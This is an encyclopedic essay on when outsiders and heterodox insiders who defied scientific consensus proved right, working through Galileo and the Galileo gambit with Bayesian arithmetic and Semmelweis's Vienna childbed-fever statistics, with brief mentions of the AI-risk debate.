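# Outsider dissent against scientific establishments and when it proved right

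## Outsiders, consensus and what it means to be proved right

Outsider dissent in science occurs when people without training or a position in a field reject its conclusions. The best-known dissenters turned out to be right, including Alfred Wegener on the movement of continents, Ignaz Semmelweis on handwashing in hospitals and Barry Marshall on the bacteria behind stomach ulcers, though they were not all outsiders in the same way. Far more people have challenged specialists and been wrong, but few of them are written about. Outsider dissent is also part of the current debate over AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI systems cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Many of the early warnings came from outside AI research, and some of the people who disagree with them are also outsiders.

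When experts and a dissenter exchange long technical arguments, a layperson can't check any of them. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes this experience in his Slate Star Codex essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history. The book seemed obviously correct, then the rebuttals did, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other authors of the same kind. Some were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky, but they contradicted one another. Noah's Flood can't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. His sense of being convinced was evidently worthless in that field, so he sided with the professors.

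Alexander's reasoning can be expressed with a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. The odds on the claim after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by that ratio. If false theories produce convincing books as often as true ones do, the ratio for "this book convinced me" is 1, and a reader who began at odds of 1 to 99 stays there. The ratio is probably above 1, since true theories presumably have some advantage in argument, but even a ratio of 2 only raises that reader's probability from 1 per cent to about 2. Alexander confines the policy to fields he knows little about and where deceptive arguments are notorious. He also concedes that only people who never learn to shrug off strange arguments can find out that something basic is wrong.

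Much of an expert's argument consists of what the philosopher Alvin Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice can't check from personal knowledge. In *Experts* (2001), he listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might be able to use instead: how the two sides perform in argument, how many other experts agree with each, how third parties rate them (credentials included), what interests and biases they have, and how often they have been right before. Each can mislead. For example, the number of experts who agree is a poor guide if everyone on one side repeats whatever a guru believes, because the hundredth follower adds no evidence to the first.

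Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks the problem goes deeper. Well-prepared debaters will outperform real experts who are bad at debating. Dissenters who can't deny that a consensus exists can call it groupthink, as climate contrarians regularly do. To answer them, a novice would have to know how much scientists in that field should rely on one another. Some reliance is healthy (a biologist takes the theory of evolution partly on trust), and it takes expertise to tell when there is too much. Levy concludes that Goldman's criteria help people who already trust good sources extend that trust to new ones, but do little for people who don't know whom to trust. That seems right about the hardest disputes. Others look harder than they are because people use "outsider", "establishment" and "right" loosely.

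### Lacking training, lacking a position, disagreeing

David Smith, a retired print technician in Yorkshire, had no training or position in mathematics. Quanta Magazine reported in *Hobbyist Finds Math's Elusive 'Einstein' Tile* (2023) that he was playing with shapes in a software package in November 2022 when he made the "hat", a single tile that covers the plane but only in patterns that never repeat. Craig Kaplan, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, recalls in *The Path to Aperiodic Monotiles* (2025) that Smith emailed him a drawing of it. The two then worked out a proof with Chaim Goodman-Strauss and Joseph Samuel Myers, and Smith is the first author of the resulting paper, *An aperiodic monotile* (2023). But Smith contradicted nobody, because he was answering an old open question about whether such a tile existed.

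Katalin Karikó was a trained biochemist at the University of Pennsylvania, but she lacked a secure position there. She wanted to treat disease with messenger RNA, the molecule that carries genetic instructions to a cell's protein-making machinery. The university demoted her from a faculty position in 1995, according to Times Higher Education's *Vaccine pioneers overcame rejection and demotion to win Nobel*. It also refused her a tenure-track post, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Penn official once told Katalin Karikó she was ‘not of faculty quality’* (2023), at a time when most scientists thought the molecule was so hard to work with that trying was a waste of time. They doubted whether a line of research would succeed, and defying that doubt is a milder form of dissent than rejecting a settled belief about nature.

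Dan Shechtman was a trained scientist with a job when he defied a settled belief. In April 1982 he saw an image of atoms in an orderly arrangement that never repeats, which scientists considered impossible. The head of his research group gave him a crystallography textbook and a few days later asked him to leave the group, according to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (2011) announced his Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of quasicrystals.

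Shechtman's loudest opponent was Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel prizes, one of them for peace. Pauling was a leading member of the scientific establishment when he wrongly rejected quasicrystals, but he also made mistakes as an outsider to medicine. He claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold, and when medical researchers ran studies and found no such effects, he accused them of fraud and careless science. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses him as the model of an expert who passes judgement in a field where he has no competence.

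His case also shows that a person is an outsider only relative to a particular question. Some questions have no complete insiders. Ballantyne's example is what caused the extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which killed off the dinosaurs. The evidence comes from palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography, and hardly anyone has mastered all four. He also allows that looking into a question in someone else's field can be reasonable even when announcing a confident answer would not be.

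The kind of outsider who causes the layperson's problem lacks training or a position in a field and also challenges what its specialists believe. Smith does not meet the second condition. Shechtman was a heterodox insider, a trained and employed member of a field who rejects one of its main conclusions. Popular lists of rejected geniuses group all of these people together, often to support the Galileo gambit, the argument that a claim is probably right because experts reject it, as they once rejected Galileo. Such a list has little bearing on an untrained person who contradicts the specialists, because most of the people on it may have been in a different situation.

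### The layers of an establishment

In *Contrarians, Crackpots, and Consensus* (2015), Alexander pictured the scientific establishment as a pyramid. Specialists, such as those who run the studies on dietary cholesterol, are at the top. Researchers in the wider field are on the second level; they go to the same conferences but learn of new results second-hand. The third level is the people who write official guidelines, set curricula and edit journals. Journalists share the fourth level with practitioners such as doctors and teachers, and the general public is at the bottom. Findings travel down slowly, and companies and lobbies with money at stake can delay them, so each level may believe something different for a surprisingly long time.

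Alexander explains the reputation of Gary Taubes this way. Taubes, a science journalist, argued that low-carbohydrate diets could solve the obesity epidemic. Alexander thinks this main theory has not fared well but several supporting points have: large parts of nutrition science have eased up on dietary cholesterol, dropped the advice against fat and become tougher on sugar. But some specialists seem to have accepted those points already when Taubes published. Researchers in the wider field were vaguely aware of them, the official guidelines reflected them poorly, and they were new to doctors, journalists and the public. Taubes therefore seemed to people at the bottom of the pyramid to be defying the experts, although he was repeating what specialists at the top already believed and adding a mistake of his own.

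The case of the serotonin theory of depression is better documented than the Taubes case, but less clear-cut. The theory attributes depression to an abnormality in serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. *The serotonin theory of depression* (Moncrieff and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the research and found no consistent evidence of a link between the two. Newspapers treated this as a revelation, but specialists were mostly unsurprised. Michael Bloomfield, a psychiatrist at University College London, told the Science Media Centre, which gathers expert comment for journalists, that the findings were "really unsurprising". *The Serotonin Fixation* (2022), written by a group of senior psychiatrists for Psychiatric Times, likened the review to a refutation of the medieval theory of black bile.

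The record partly supports those who shrugged off the review. Lacasse and Leo's *Serotonin and Depression* (2005) had compared antidepressant advertisements with the scientific literature and found little evidence there for the advertised claim that the drugs boost serotonin levels. *The serotonin theory of depression*, in The Pharmaceutical Journal, pointed out that the Royal College of Psychiatrists had called the chemical-imbalance idea an "over-simplification" in 2019. But Moncrieff and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that 80 per cent or more of the public think the imbalance is an established cause of depression, and many general practitioners share the belief. *Where do “chemical imbalance” beliefs come from?*, a study of how people came by the idea, reports that many non-professionals were shocked by the review and felt duped by drug advertising and their doctors.

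Still, "everyone knew that" overstates it. Specialists had abandoned the simple story of a serotonin deficiency, but some still thought serotonin played a role in depression. Moncrieff and colleagues could also point to leading researchers who endorsed the theory and to standard textbooks that gave it qualified support. Thirty-six experts, led from King's College London, published a critique of the review, which they would have had little reason to do if the field had already discarded the theory. *Serotonin's Role in Mental Health Is More Complex than We Thought* (Hlavinka, 2026) describes a continuing debate over whether chemical imbalances cause depression.

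A consensus is a conclusion that nearly all specialists who have examined a question accept. Guidelines, textbooks and the family doctor's advice are indirect evidence of it. To find out whether a dissenter defied a consensus, it helps to identify the exact claim and then check what specialists had published about it before the dissenter spoke up. Their later recollections are less useful, because people like to think they knew the answer all along.

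### Questions nobody examined

The words "who have examined a question" matter because a newspaper report that no expert believes a claim could mean either that a hundred specialists have looked into it and none accepts it, or that no specialist has looked into it.

Alexander contrasts the theory that vaccines cause autism with AI risk as he found it around 2007. Every expert in the relevant field has an opinion on the vaccine theory, and they all reject it. People told him that no legitimate AI expert was seriously worried about AI risk. When he checked, this was mostly true, but none was specifically *un*worried either, because it wasn't their area. This is one blogger's recollection rather than a survey, so it is limited evidence. He gives a more modest example from his own profession. A very small 1996 study reported excellent results from choline, a nutrient, in patients with a hard-to-treat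 form of bipolar disorder. Other papers had cited it about 110 times by the time he wrote, but as far as he could find, nobody had followed it up, because doing so was no one's particular job.

Silence of that kind is little evidence for or against a claim, but it sometimes reflects a judgement. Alexander admits that astronomers also ignore Time Cube, an internet theory about the nature of the day that is too hopeless to be worth refuting. Experts ignore some ideas because they have never come across them and others because they dismissed them after a brief look. A specialist's quick dismissal is some evidence against an idea, although Karikó's colleagues had also taken a brief look at her work. It is useful to ask whether anyone can give the specialist's reason for neglecting a claim, even in one line.

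### Three senses of "proved right"

When later evidence favours a dissenter, "she was right" can mean that her conclusion was true, that her reasons for it were true, or that the evidence available at the time justified her belief. People switch between these meanings without noticing.

A true conclusion can rest on false reasons. Victorian sanitary reformers wanted filth out of the cities because they thought foul air caused cholera. Clearing away sewage did prevent cholera, but it did so by keeping the drinking water clean. A belief and the reasons for it can also prove correct later even though nobody had grounds for confidence in the belief at the time. Ballantyne holds that trespassers who arrive at the truth do so by luck, without having responded reliably to the evidence. That is too sweeping, since some outsiders learn the field first, but stories of vindicated genius leave out the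 possibility of luck. Experts can also be wrong. Many of Isaac Newton's views were mistaken, but Ballantyne still counts him as an expert on the physics of his day because he had the evidence then available and the skill to weigh it.

A dissenter can therefore be right even when the experts who doubted the claim were reasonable. Most results that contradict well-tested theory come from errors, so it was reasonable for a crystallographer to suspect one in Shechtman's first image. That doesn't settle how long the suspicion stayed reasonable as evidence came in, or whether it was reasonable to throw him out of the group.

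Which sense of being proved right matters depends on what one wants to know. The truth of the conclusion matters when deciding whether a claim deserves research, even if the dissenter's reasons for it were bad. When deciding whether to trust the same person next time, justification matters most, because a lucky guess doesn't make the next one more likely to be right. A dissenter also usually makes several claims at once, which need to be judged separately. Alexander observes that the temperament that leads people to attack a field where it is wrong also leads them to attack it where it is right. He thinks two critics of antidepressants, Irving Kirsch and Robert Whitaker, moved in this way from "less effective than doctors thought" to "worthless for most people".

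Vindication is different from adoption. A claim is vindicated when later evidence shows that it was true despite having been rejected, whereas adoption only means that a field or the public has come to accept an idea. Most of the public and many doctors came to believe the serotonin-deficiency story, though evidence never showed it to be true. Shechtman's and Karikó's Nobel prizes are, strictly, adoption too. Shechtman was vindicated by crystals that other laboratories could examine, and Karikó by vaccines that worked. Even when a claim is vindicated, its early supporters may not get the credit. Alexander expects members of the field to receive the honours for a new view, while people remember the early contrarians for whatever they got wrong.

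Adoption has some value as evidence. If specialists who once ignored a claim examine it independently and accept it despite having something to lose by agreeing, a layperson has good reason to think it more likely to be true. If they follow a few leaders or a fashion, Goldman's point about the guru applies, and their numbers add little. Alexander noted in 2015 that many more AI researchers had taken an interest in AI risk since 2007. How much this adoption should count depends on why they changed their minds.

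## Galileo's case and the argument named after him

Galileo Galilei argued that the Earth moves around the sun, and in 1633 the Roman Inquisition, a Catholic court that tried offences against the faith, convicted him of suspicion of heresy. People who reject a scientific consensus often compare themselves to him. The comparison tends to rest on the largely inaccurate assumptions that he was an outsider, that the scientists of his day rejected him and that he had proof.

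### Galileo's standing

Galileo left the University of Pisa without a degree but soon made a career in mathematics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Galileo Galilei* (2005) recounts. He became a lecturer at Pisa in 1589 with help from Christoph Clavius, a professor at the Jesuits' college in Rome, and moved to a much better-paid chair at Padua in 1592. In 1609 he heard about a Dutch spyglass that magnified two or three times. He built one that magnified twenty times and pointed it at the sky. His short book *Starry Messenger* (March 1610) reported mountains on the Moon and four moons around Jupiter. He named the four moons after the Medici, the ruling family of Tuscany, who made him chief mathematician and philosopher to the Grand Duke and gave him a professorship with hardly any duties.

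Other specialists soon accepted the discoveries. Johannes Kepler, the imperial mathematician in Prague, praised the book. The Jesuits in Rome tried to check its claims with a telescope they had built themselves. They had little success at first, so their early doubts were reasonable. *Galileo knowledge of optics and the functioning of the telescope revised* (2013) quotes a letter of December 1610 in which Clavius asked why Galileo's telescopes had such large lenses if he then covered most of the glass. Galileo knew that the cover made the image sharper, but he gave Clavius other reasons instead. The Jesuits still confirmed the observations (though Clavius never accepted the mountains on the Moon) and held a banquet for Galileo when he visited Rome in 1611.

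Galileo was a heterodox insider on the arrangement of the planets, as well qualified as almost anyone in Europe. He was closer to an outsider in philosophy and theology. Universities of the time employed mathematicians to calculate and philosophers to explain what the heavens were made of and why things moved. Galileo claimed the philosophers' subject as well as mathematics. In 1615 he also wrote about how to interpret the Bible, correcting theologians although he was a layman.

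### What the evidence supported

Astronomers had three systems to choose from. In antiquity, Ptolemy had put a motionless Earth at the centre. Nicolaus Copernicus put the sun there in 1543. Tycho Brahe, a Danish nobleman with the best observatory of his century, proposed a compromise in which the planets circle the sun while the sun, the moon and the stars circle a motionless Earth.

In Ptolemy's system Venus always stays on our side of the sun, so it can never look full. Late in 1610 Galileo refuted this system by watching Venus go through a complete set of phases like the Moon's, which it can do only if it also passes behind the sun. But Venus circles the sun in Tycho's system too, so the phases fitted Tycho's system as well as Copernicus's, as *Galileo's Double Star* points out. The sun, the Moon and the planets appear to move the same way from Earth in both systems, so nobody could tell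 the systems apart by watching those motions.

The stars offered a better test. If the Earth travels around the sun, the stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, which astronomers call annual parallax. Nobody had seen it. Copernicans replied that the stars were too far away for the shift to show, but Tycho saw that this reply had an awkward consequence. The historian of astronomy Christopher Graney (2021), in *Galileo between Jesuits*, explains the geometry. The farther away a star is, the larger it must be to look as wide as it does. Seen from the star, the apparent width of the Earth's orbit equals the star's yearly shift as seen from here. Therefore:

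width of the star ÷ width of the Earth's orbit = apparent width of the star ÷ yearly shift of the star

Riccioli, a Jesuit astronomer, used a telescope to measure the width of Sirius, the most prominent star, and published a figure of 18 seconds of arc, a hundredth of the width of the full Moon. Suppose astronomers would have noticed a yearly shift of 10 seconds in the star's position. They saw none, so if the Earth orbited the Sun, Sirius had to be more than 1.8 times as wide as the Earth's orbit. Tycho thought stars that large were absurd. In his own system the stars could lie just beyond Saturn and be of ordinary size. Kepler accepted the giant stars and thought they showed God's ability to create on a vast scale.

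Tycho's reasoning was sound, but the measurements were wrong. The star discs that astronomers saw through small telescopes came from light spreading as it passed through the instrument. According to *Of Mites and Men* (2018), the first evidence of this was Jeremiah Horrocks's observation that a star vanishes all at once when the Moon passes in front of it, whereas a wide disc would fade out. Horrocks's observation appeared in print about twenty years after Galileo's death. Until then, telescopic observations seemed to support Tycho, and *The Vatican and the Fallibility of Science* (2024) describes his argument as apparently growing stronger over time.

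Riccioli still considered it decisive in 1651. *126 Arguments Concerning the Motion of the Earth* (2011) lists the 49 arguments for the Earth's motion and the 77 against it that he had collected. He believed he could answer all of the 49 and most of the 77, so the count settled nothing for him. He relied on a few objections that he thought nobody had answered, chiefly the sizes of the stars and the lack of any physical sign that the Earth rotates, such as a slight bend in the path of a cannonball. (The bend is real, but it was too small for anyone to detect at the time.)

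Galileo disposed of one popular objection, that if the Earth turned eastward, a stone dropped from a tower would land to the west of it. He answered that the stone keeps the eastward motion it shared with the tower, just as a stone dropped from the mast of a moving ship lands at the foot of the mast. This explained why nobody notices the Earth moving, but it didn't show that the Earth moves. For that he relied on the tides. He thought the Earth's daily and yearly motions add together on one side of the globe and oppose each other on the other, so that the seas speed up, slow down and slosh about in their basins. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that produces one tide a day at a fixed hour. Sailors knew there were two a day, at times that shifted from day to day. Galileo explained the extra tide by saying the water overshoots and swings back like a pendulum. Kepler and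 others had already linked the tides to the Moon, an idea Galileo dismissed as occult. He was also wrong about comets. Tycho had shown that they travel among the planets, but Galileo insisted they were an optical effect in the atmosphere.

An informed astronomer of the 1630s could therefore rule out Ptolemy but couldn't prove Copernicus right against Tycho. Graney argues this forcefully, and because he works for the Vatican's observatory, readers may suspect a conflict of interest. But anyone can check the old measurements, and the encyclopedia also calls the star-size considerations compelling. Galileo was right that the Earth moves, but his favourite argument for it was wrong, and he was more confident than the evidence allowed.

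### What the Church ruled

In February 1616 eleven consultants to the Inquisition called the Copernican theory "foolish and absurd in philosophy" and formally heretical, because it contradicted the Bible. "Philosophy" then included natural science, so they condemned the theory on both scientific and theological grounds. Graney (2012), in *Francesco Ingoli's essay to Galileo*, traces the scientific grounds to Tycho. A month earlier the clergyman Francesco Ingoli had sent Galileo an essay against Copernicus, which the Inquisition had probably commissioned. Most of its arguments were mathematical or physical, and Ingoli had taken most of those from Tycho. One that he devised himself got the geometry of parallax backwards. Ingoli asked Galileo to answer the weightier scientific arguments but did not ask him to answer the theological ones.

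Graney concludes that the condemnation was partly a scientific judgement. That is plausible for the consultants' opinion, but it doesn't explain what the Church did with that opinion. Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, a leading theologian and member of the Inquisition, had written in 1615 that if someone proved the Earth's motion, the Church would have to reinterpret the Bible, but that until then the literal meaning stood. Under that rule, Catholics could use an unproved theory for calculation but could not assert it. Bellarmine warned Galileo against the theory in late February 1616, and in March the Church suspended Copernicus's book. A revised version followed in 1620, with ten edits that removed or softened passages presenting the Earth's motion as real.

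Galileo's *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* (1632) plainly favoured Copernicus's theory, and the Inquisition summoned him to Rome. On 22 June 1633 it made him renounce the theory on his knees and sentenced him to prison, which it then commuted to house arrest for the rest of his life. The Museo Galileo's *Sentence of condemnation of Galileo* shows that the judges suspected him of believing that the sun stands still and that an opinion may be "held and defended as probable" after the Church has declared it contrary to Scripture. Astronomical evidence could not have cleared him of the second suspicion, and merely calling the theory defensible was enough to commit the offence.

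In 1757 the Jesuit Pietro Lazzari, a consultant to the Inquisition, argued for lifting the prohibitions. He maintained that excellent astronomers had had serious objections in 1616, but that Isaac Newton's physics could now explain the Earth's motion, and that in 1728 the English astronomer James Bradley had detected an effect of that motion on starlight. This later evidence vindicated Galileo's conclusion.

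### The form of the gambit

The Galileo gambit turns this story into an argument:

1. The experts of Galileo's day rejected his claim.
2. His claim was true.
3. Experts today reject this new claim.
4. Therefore the new claim is probably true.

Medical sceptics were using the name "Galileo gambit" by March 2005, when a surgeon who blogs as Orac published *The Galileo Gambit* on Respectful Insolence. He probably didn't coin the name, since he introduced it with "Some call it". He criticised promoters of alternative medicine for comparing themselves to Galileo and Semmelweis, and said Galileo was a bad example for them because the Church, not his fellow scientists, persecuted him. That is true of the trial, although many astronomers thought Galileo was wrong about the Earth's motion.

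The reply to this argument is older than the argument's name. A reader's comment under Orac's post quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan, who wrote that people laughed at Columbus, Fulton and the Wright brothers, "But they also laughed at Bozo the Clown." Michael Shermer, who wrote *Why People Believe Weird Things*, has a version with the Marx Brothers. Shermer also disputes a saying often credited to Schopenhauer, that all truth passes through ridicule and violent opposition before people accept it as self-evident. He replies that many true ideas skipped these stages. Scientists largely ignored Einstein's relativity until evidence for it arrived in 1919, and nobody opposed it violently.

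Galileo's case shows at most that experts sometimes reject a true claim. The gambit's conclusion requires that most of the claims experts reject are true, which is a much stronger claim, and adding more names doesn't establish it. Orac reprints a long list of expert blunders that had circulated online for years, from Lord Kelvin's statement that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible to a record company's rejection of the Beatles. Even if all the quotations are genuine, which he doubts, the compiler looked for rejections that proved wrong and left out those that proved right. In Scientific American's *How Galileo Battled the Science Deniers of His Time*, the astrophysicist Mario Livio objects that Galileo was right "because he was right" and not because he was one against many.

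Browne and Kavanagh, in *You're probably not Galileo*, describe the Galileo gambit as an informal fallacy that treats mockery or an opposing consensus as a reason to take a theory seriously without meaningful evidence for it. Their definition also covers a more modest version, in which a dissenter admits that the claim is probably false but argues that rejection by experts makes it somewhat more likely to be true than it was before. Answering this version takes some arithmetic. Pointing out that most rejected claims are false isn't enough, because they could be false mostly for other reasons.

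### What a rejection is worth

By Bayes' rule, a rejection multiplies the odds on a claim by the likelihood ratio, which in this case is:

share of true claims that experts reject ÷ share of false claims that experts reject

Suppose that 1 per cent of 10,000 unorthodox claims are true, and that experts reject 50 per cent of the true ones and 95 per cent of the false ones. These numbers are invented, and real counts of failed dissenters are hard to find.

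| | Experts reject | Experts do not reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| False claims | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |
| All claims | 9,455 | 545 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,455 rejected claims, 50 are true, or about 0.5 per cent. The formula gives the same answer, since multiplying the odds of 1 to 99 by 0.50 ÷ 0.95 gives about 1 to 188. Rejection therefore roughly halves the chance that a claim is true, even though these experts reject half of the true claims they see.

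The table also shows why lists of wronged geniuses are easy to compile. Experts rejected fifty true claims, enough to fill a book of inspiring stories, and the book could be accurate in every detail without changing the result. If experts do not reject a claim, its chance of being true rises from 1 per cent to about 9 (50 out of 545). When experts reject nearly everything unorthodox, their rare hesitation is much more informative than another rejection.

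Rejection is no evidence against a claim if experts reject true and false claims equally often. If they turn down 95 per cent of both, a claim with a 1 per cent chance of being true still has a 1 per cent chance after being rejected. This could happen if they throw away every manuscript from an unknown sender without reading it. A dissenter who complains of such treatment may well have a point, but it is only a reason to ignore the rejection, not to think the claim more likely than it was before. Similarly, when a court condemns a theory because it conflicts with the Bible, the verdict has little to do with whether the theory is true. The trial of 1633, the best-known part of Galileo's story, is therefore almost no guide to how far anyone should trust astronomers.

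Rejection would count *in favour* of a claim only if experts rejected a larger share of true claims than of false ones. With the invented figures reversed, they would reject 95 per cent of true claims and 50 per cent of false ones. Rejection would then raise the chance that a claim is true from 1 per cent to 1.9 per cent, leaving it almost certainly false. To raise that chance above 50 per cent, experts would have to reject true claims at more than 99 times the rate of false ones. Even if they rejected every true claim, they would have to accept about 99 of every 100 false ones.

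On a narrow subject, a group could be more likely to reject well-founded claims than silly ones. A company's scientists might fight a well-founded report that its product is dangerous and ignore a silly one, because only the well-founded report threatens sales. Dissenters often allege this kind of bias. Orac mentions Hulda Clark, who claimed to have a cure for cancer and AIDS that the scientific establishment could not accept, and creationists who treat each rebuttal as proof that they are a threat. But their argument then depends on the allegation of suppression, which needs evidence other than the rejection itself.

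The 1 per cent starting point would also be far too low for a new observation by a professor with the best telescope in Europe. And anyone who can examine the experts' reasons should not rely on their rejection alone. Riccioli's case against a moving Earth rested heavily on the width of the stars, which looked like discs through a telescope. Once astronomers knew that the discs were spurious, his rejection lost much of its force, however good an astronomer he was.

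### Rejected is not refuted

One version of the appeal to Galileo, that rejecting a claim does not refute it, is correct. In the invented example one rejected claim in 189 is true, and a claim with those odds may still be worth testing, depending on the cost of the test and the value of the claim if true. A cheap test of a possible cancer drug could be justified at 1 in 189, while ten years' work on a minor curiosity could not. Shermer is right that scientists can't be expected to test every fantastic claim, but they can test some, and a dissenter who asks only for a test isn't committing the gambit.

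People who have heard the gambit too often can make the opposite error of treating every dissenter as a crank, someone who holds to a claim whatever the evidence and does not engage with the field's objections. Rejection by experts is a poor guide to how a dissenter handles evidence. In the invented example, someone who declared every rejected claim false would be right more than 99 per cent of the time but would still miss half of the true claims.

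The NESS's *An Open-Letter to All Cranks* (2022), by the physician and sceptic Steven Novella, comes close to this error but mostly avoids it. Novella tells his correspondents that it is a delusion to think admired geniuses were rejected as cranks in their own time, since Galileo and others like him published and argued within the mainstream. He advises them to ask experts humbly where the mistake is, and promises that if there is none, this approach will eventually lead to acceptance. His description fits Galileo, except that Galileo was not humble. The promise is more doubtful, since Dan Shechtman also worked within the mainstream and still had to leave his research group.

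Judging dissenters by how they argue can mean dismissing some who are right. In 1614 the Jesuit astronomer Christoph Scheiner and his student Johann Georg Locher described Copernicans who responded to the star-size calculation by accepting that the stars were enormous and citing the majesty of the Creator, a reply the two men found laughable. It does look like the kind of excuse a crank would make to save a theory, but the Copernicans were right that the Earth moves.

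Judging claims one at a time is safer. Browne and Kavanagh wrote about Heather Heying and Bret Weinstein, two podcasters who rejected the medical consensus on Covid-19. Heying had compared their case to Galileo's. The podcasters claimed that the vaccines were dangerous, that the drug ivermectin was a highly effective treatment and that the virus very probably came from a laboratory. Browne and Kavanagh answered that the data strongly suggested the vaccines were extremely safe and that the evidence for ivermectin was of low quality. On the laboratory origin, they wrote only that experts thought it unlikely and could not rule it out, so a reader who dismissed all three claims would have treated an unresolved question as settled.

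## Semmelweis and handwashing in the Vienna maternity clinics

Ignaz Semmelweis was a Hungarian doctor who greatly reduced deaths in a Vienna maternity clinic in the late 1840s by making doctors and students disinfect their hands. Like Galileo, he is a standard example of someone the experts wrongly rejected. His views were heterodox, but he was an insider, with a medical degree from Vienna and a post as assistant to Johann Klein, the hospital's professor of obstetrics. The clinic's patients were dying of childbed fever, a bacterial infection now called puerperal sepsis, but doctors in the 1840s did not know that bacteria cause disease.

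### The two clinics

Vienna's General Hospital ran what was then the largest maternity hospital in the world, where poor women gave birth free of charge. It had two clinics, and an imperial decree of 1840 sent all the male students, who were training as obstetricians, to the first and all the student midwives to the second. The day and time a woman arrived determined her clinic. Admissions switched between the two at four each afternoon, except that the first clinic took everyone from Friday to Sunday. The counts below come from Semmelweis's 1861 book, *The Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis of Childbed Fever*. The percentages are recalculated because some of his are wrong.

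| Year | First clinic: death rate (per cent) | Second clinic: death rate (per cent) | First clinic: deaths out of births | Second clinic: deaths out of births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1841 | 7.8 | 3.5 | 237 of 3,036 | 86 of 2,442 |
| 1842 | 15.8 | 7.6 | 518 of 3,287 | 202 of 2,659 |
| 1843 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 274 of 3,060 | 164 of 2,739 |
| 1844 | 8.2 | 2.3 | 260 of 3,157 | 68 of 2,956 |
| 1845 | 6.9 | 2.0 | 241 of 3,492 | 66 of 3,241 |
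| 1846 | 11.4 | 2.8 | 459 of 4,010 | 105 of 3,754 |
| 1847 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 176 of 3,490 | 32 of 3,306 |
| 1848 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 45 of 3,556 | 43 of 3,219 |

Semmelweis wrote that the first clinic's death rate was on average three times the second's before 1847, and five times in 1846. The ratios calculated from his counts are lower, at about two and a half for the whole period and four for 1846. But the counts leave out many of the first clinic's deaths, because in bad periods it sent its sick patients to the general hospital, which counted their deaths as its own.

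The historian Irvine Loudon, in the James Lind Library's *Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis studies of death in childbirth*, points out that the admission rule had accidentally created a controlled trial. Because the day of admission determined which clinic a woman entered, the two groups should have been similar in age, health and difficulty of labour. Nearly 43,000 births took place from 1840 to 1846, far too many for chance to explain the gap.

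The hospital's earlier death rates were another clue. From 1784 to 1822, when its doctors did not routinely dissect corpses, about 1.3 per cent of the mothers died. In the next ten years, when they did, 5.3 per cent died. From 1833 to 1838, both clinics trained medical students and midwives, and their death rates were nearly equal, at 6.2 and 6.5 per cent. The large gap appeared only after the two groups began training in separate clinics.

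### The explanations he rejected

Many doctors on the Continent blamed childbed fever on harmful influences in the air or the earth. Semmelweis objected that such influences should have affected both clinics. He also ruled out overcrowding, since the second clinic was the more crowded. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, describe how he tested the idea that fear was killing the patients. A priest on his way to the dying used to walk through the first clinic's rooms ringing a bell, but not through the second clinic. Semmelweis persuaded him to stop ringing the bell and take another route, and the death rate did not change.

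Semmelweis also had women in the first clinic give birth lying on their sides, only because the second clinic did it that way. He compared himself to a drowning man clutching at a straw. The hospital authorities had already taken the more drastic step of having the two clinics exchange wards, according to a report by Friedrich Wieger, an obstetrician from Strasbourg who visited Semmelweis in May 1847 (translated in Kadar and Croft, 2020, *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected*). Wieger wrote that the deaths had followed the first clinic into its new rooms. The cause was therefore something the staff and students brought with them.

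Some facts still puzzled Semmelweis. Women who gave birth in the street on the way to the hospital hardly ever fell ill. In the first clinic, women whose labour lasted more than a day almost always died, while equally long labours in the second clinic were not especially dangerous.

### Kolletschka's death and the chlorine bowl

On 20 March 1847 Semmelweis came back from a holiday in Venice and learned that Jakob Kolletschka, the professor of forensic medicine, was dead. A student had pricked Kolletschka's finger with the knife during an autopsy, and an infection had spread through his body. Semmelweis's reasoning ran as follows:

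1. Kolletschka's body showed the same damage as the bodies of the mothers, and of the newborn babies who had died with them, so they all had the same disease.
2. Kolletschka fell ill because the knife carried particles from a corpse into his blood.
3. Particles from corpses therefore probably killed the mothers too.
4. Medical students and their teachers dissected corpses and then examined women internally, with hands that still smelled of the morgue after washing with soap. The student midwives did no autopsies.
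5. If doctors destroyed the particles on their hands, fewer women should die.

The theory also explained the puzzles. Nobody examined a woman who gave birth in the street, whereas doctors and students examined a woman in a long labour again and again. The first step is the weakest, because different causes can produce similar damage, but the last step gave Semmelweis something to test. In the middle of May he made everyone who entered the labour room wash in a chlorine solution, which he chose to destroy the matter that left the smell. These are his monthly figures for the first clinic:

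| Month | Births | Deaths | Per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1847 | 311 | 10 | 3.2 |
| February | 312 | 6 | 1.9 |
| March | 305 | 11 | 3.6 |
| April | 312 | 57 | 18.3 |
| May (washing begins) | 294 | 36 | 12.2 |
| June | 268 | 6 | 2.2 |
| July | 250 | 3 | 1.2 |
| August | 264 | 5 | 1.9 |
| September | 262 | 12 | 4.6 |
| October | 278 | 11 | 4.0 |
| November | 246 | 11 | 4.5 |
| December | 273 | 8 | 2.9 |
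| January 1848 | 283 | 10 | 3.5 |
| February | 291 | 2 | 0.7 |
| March | 276 | 0 | 0.0 |

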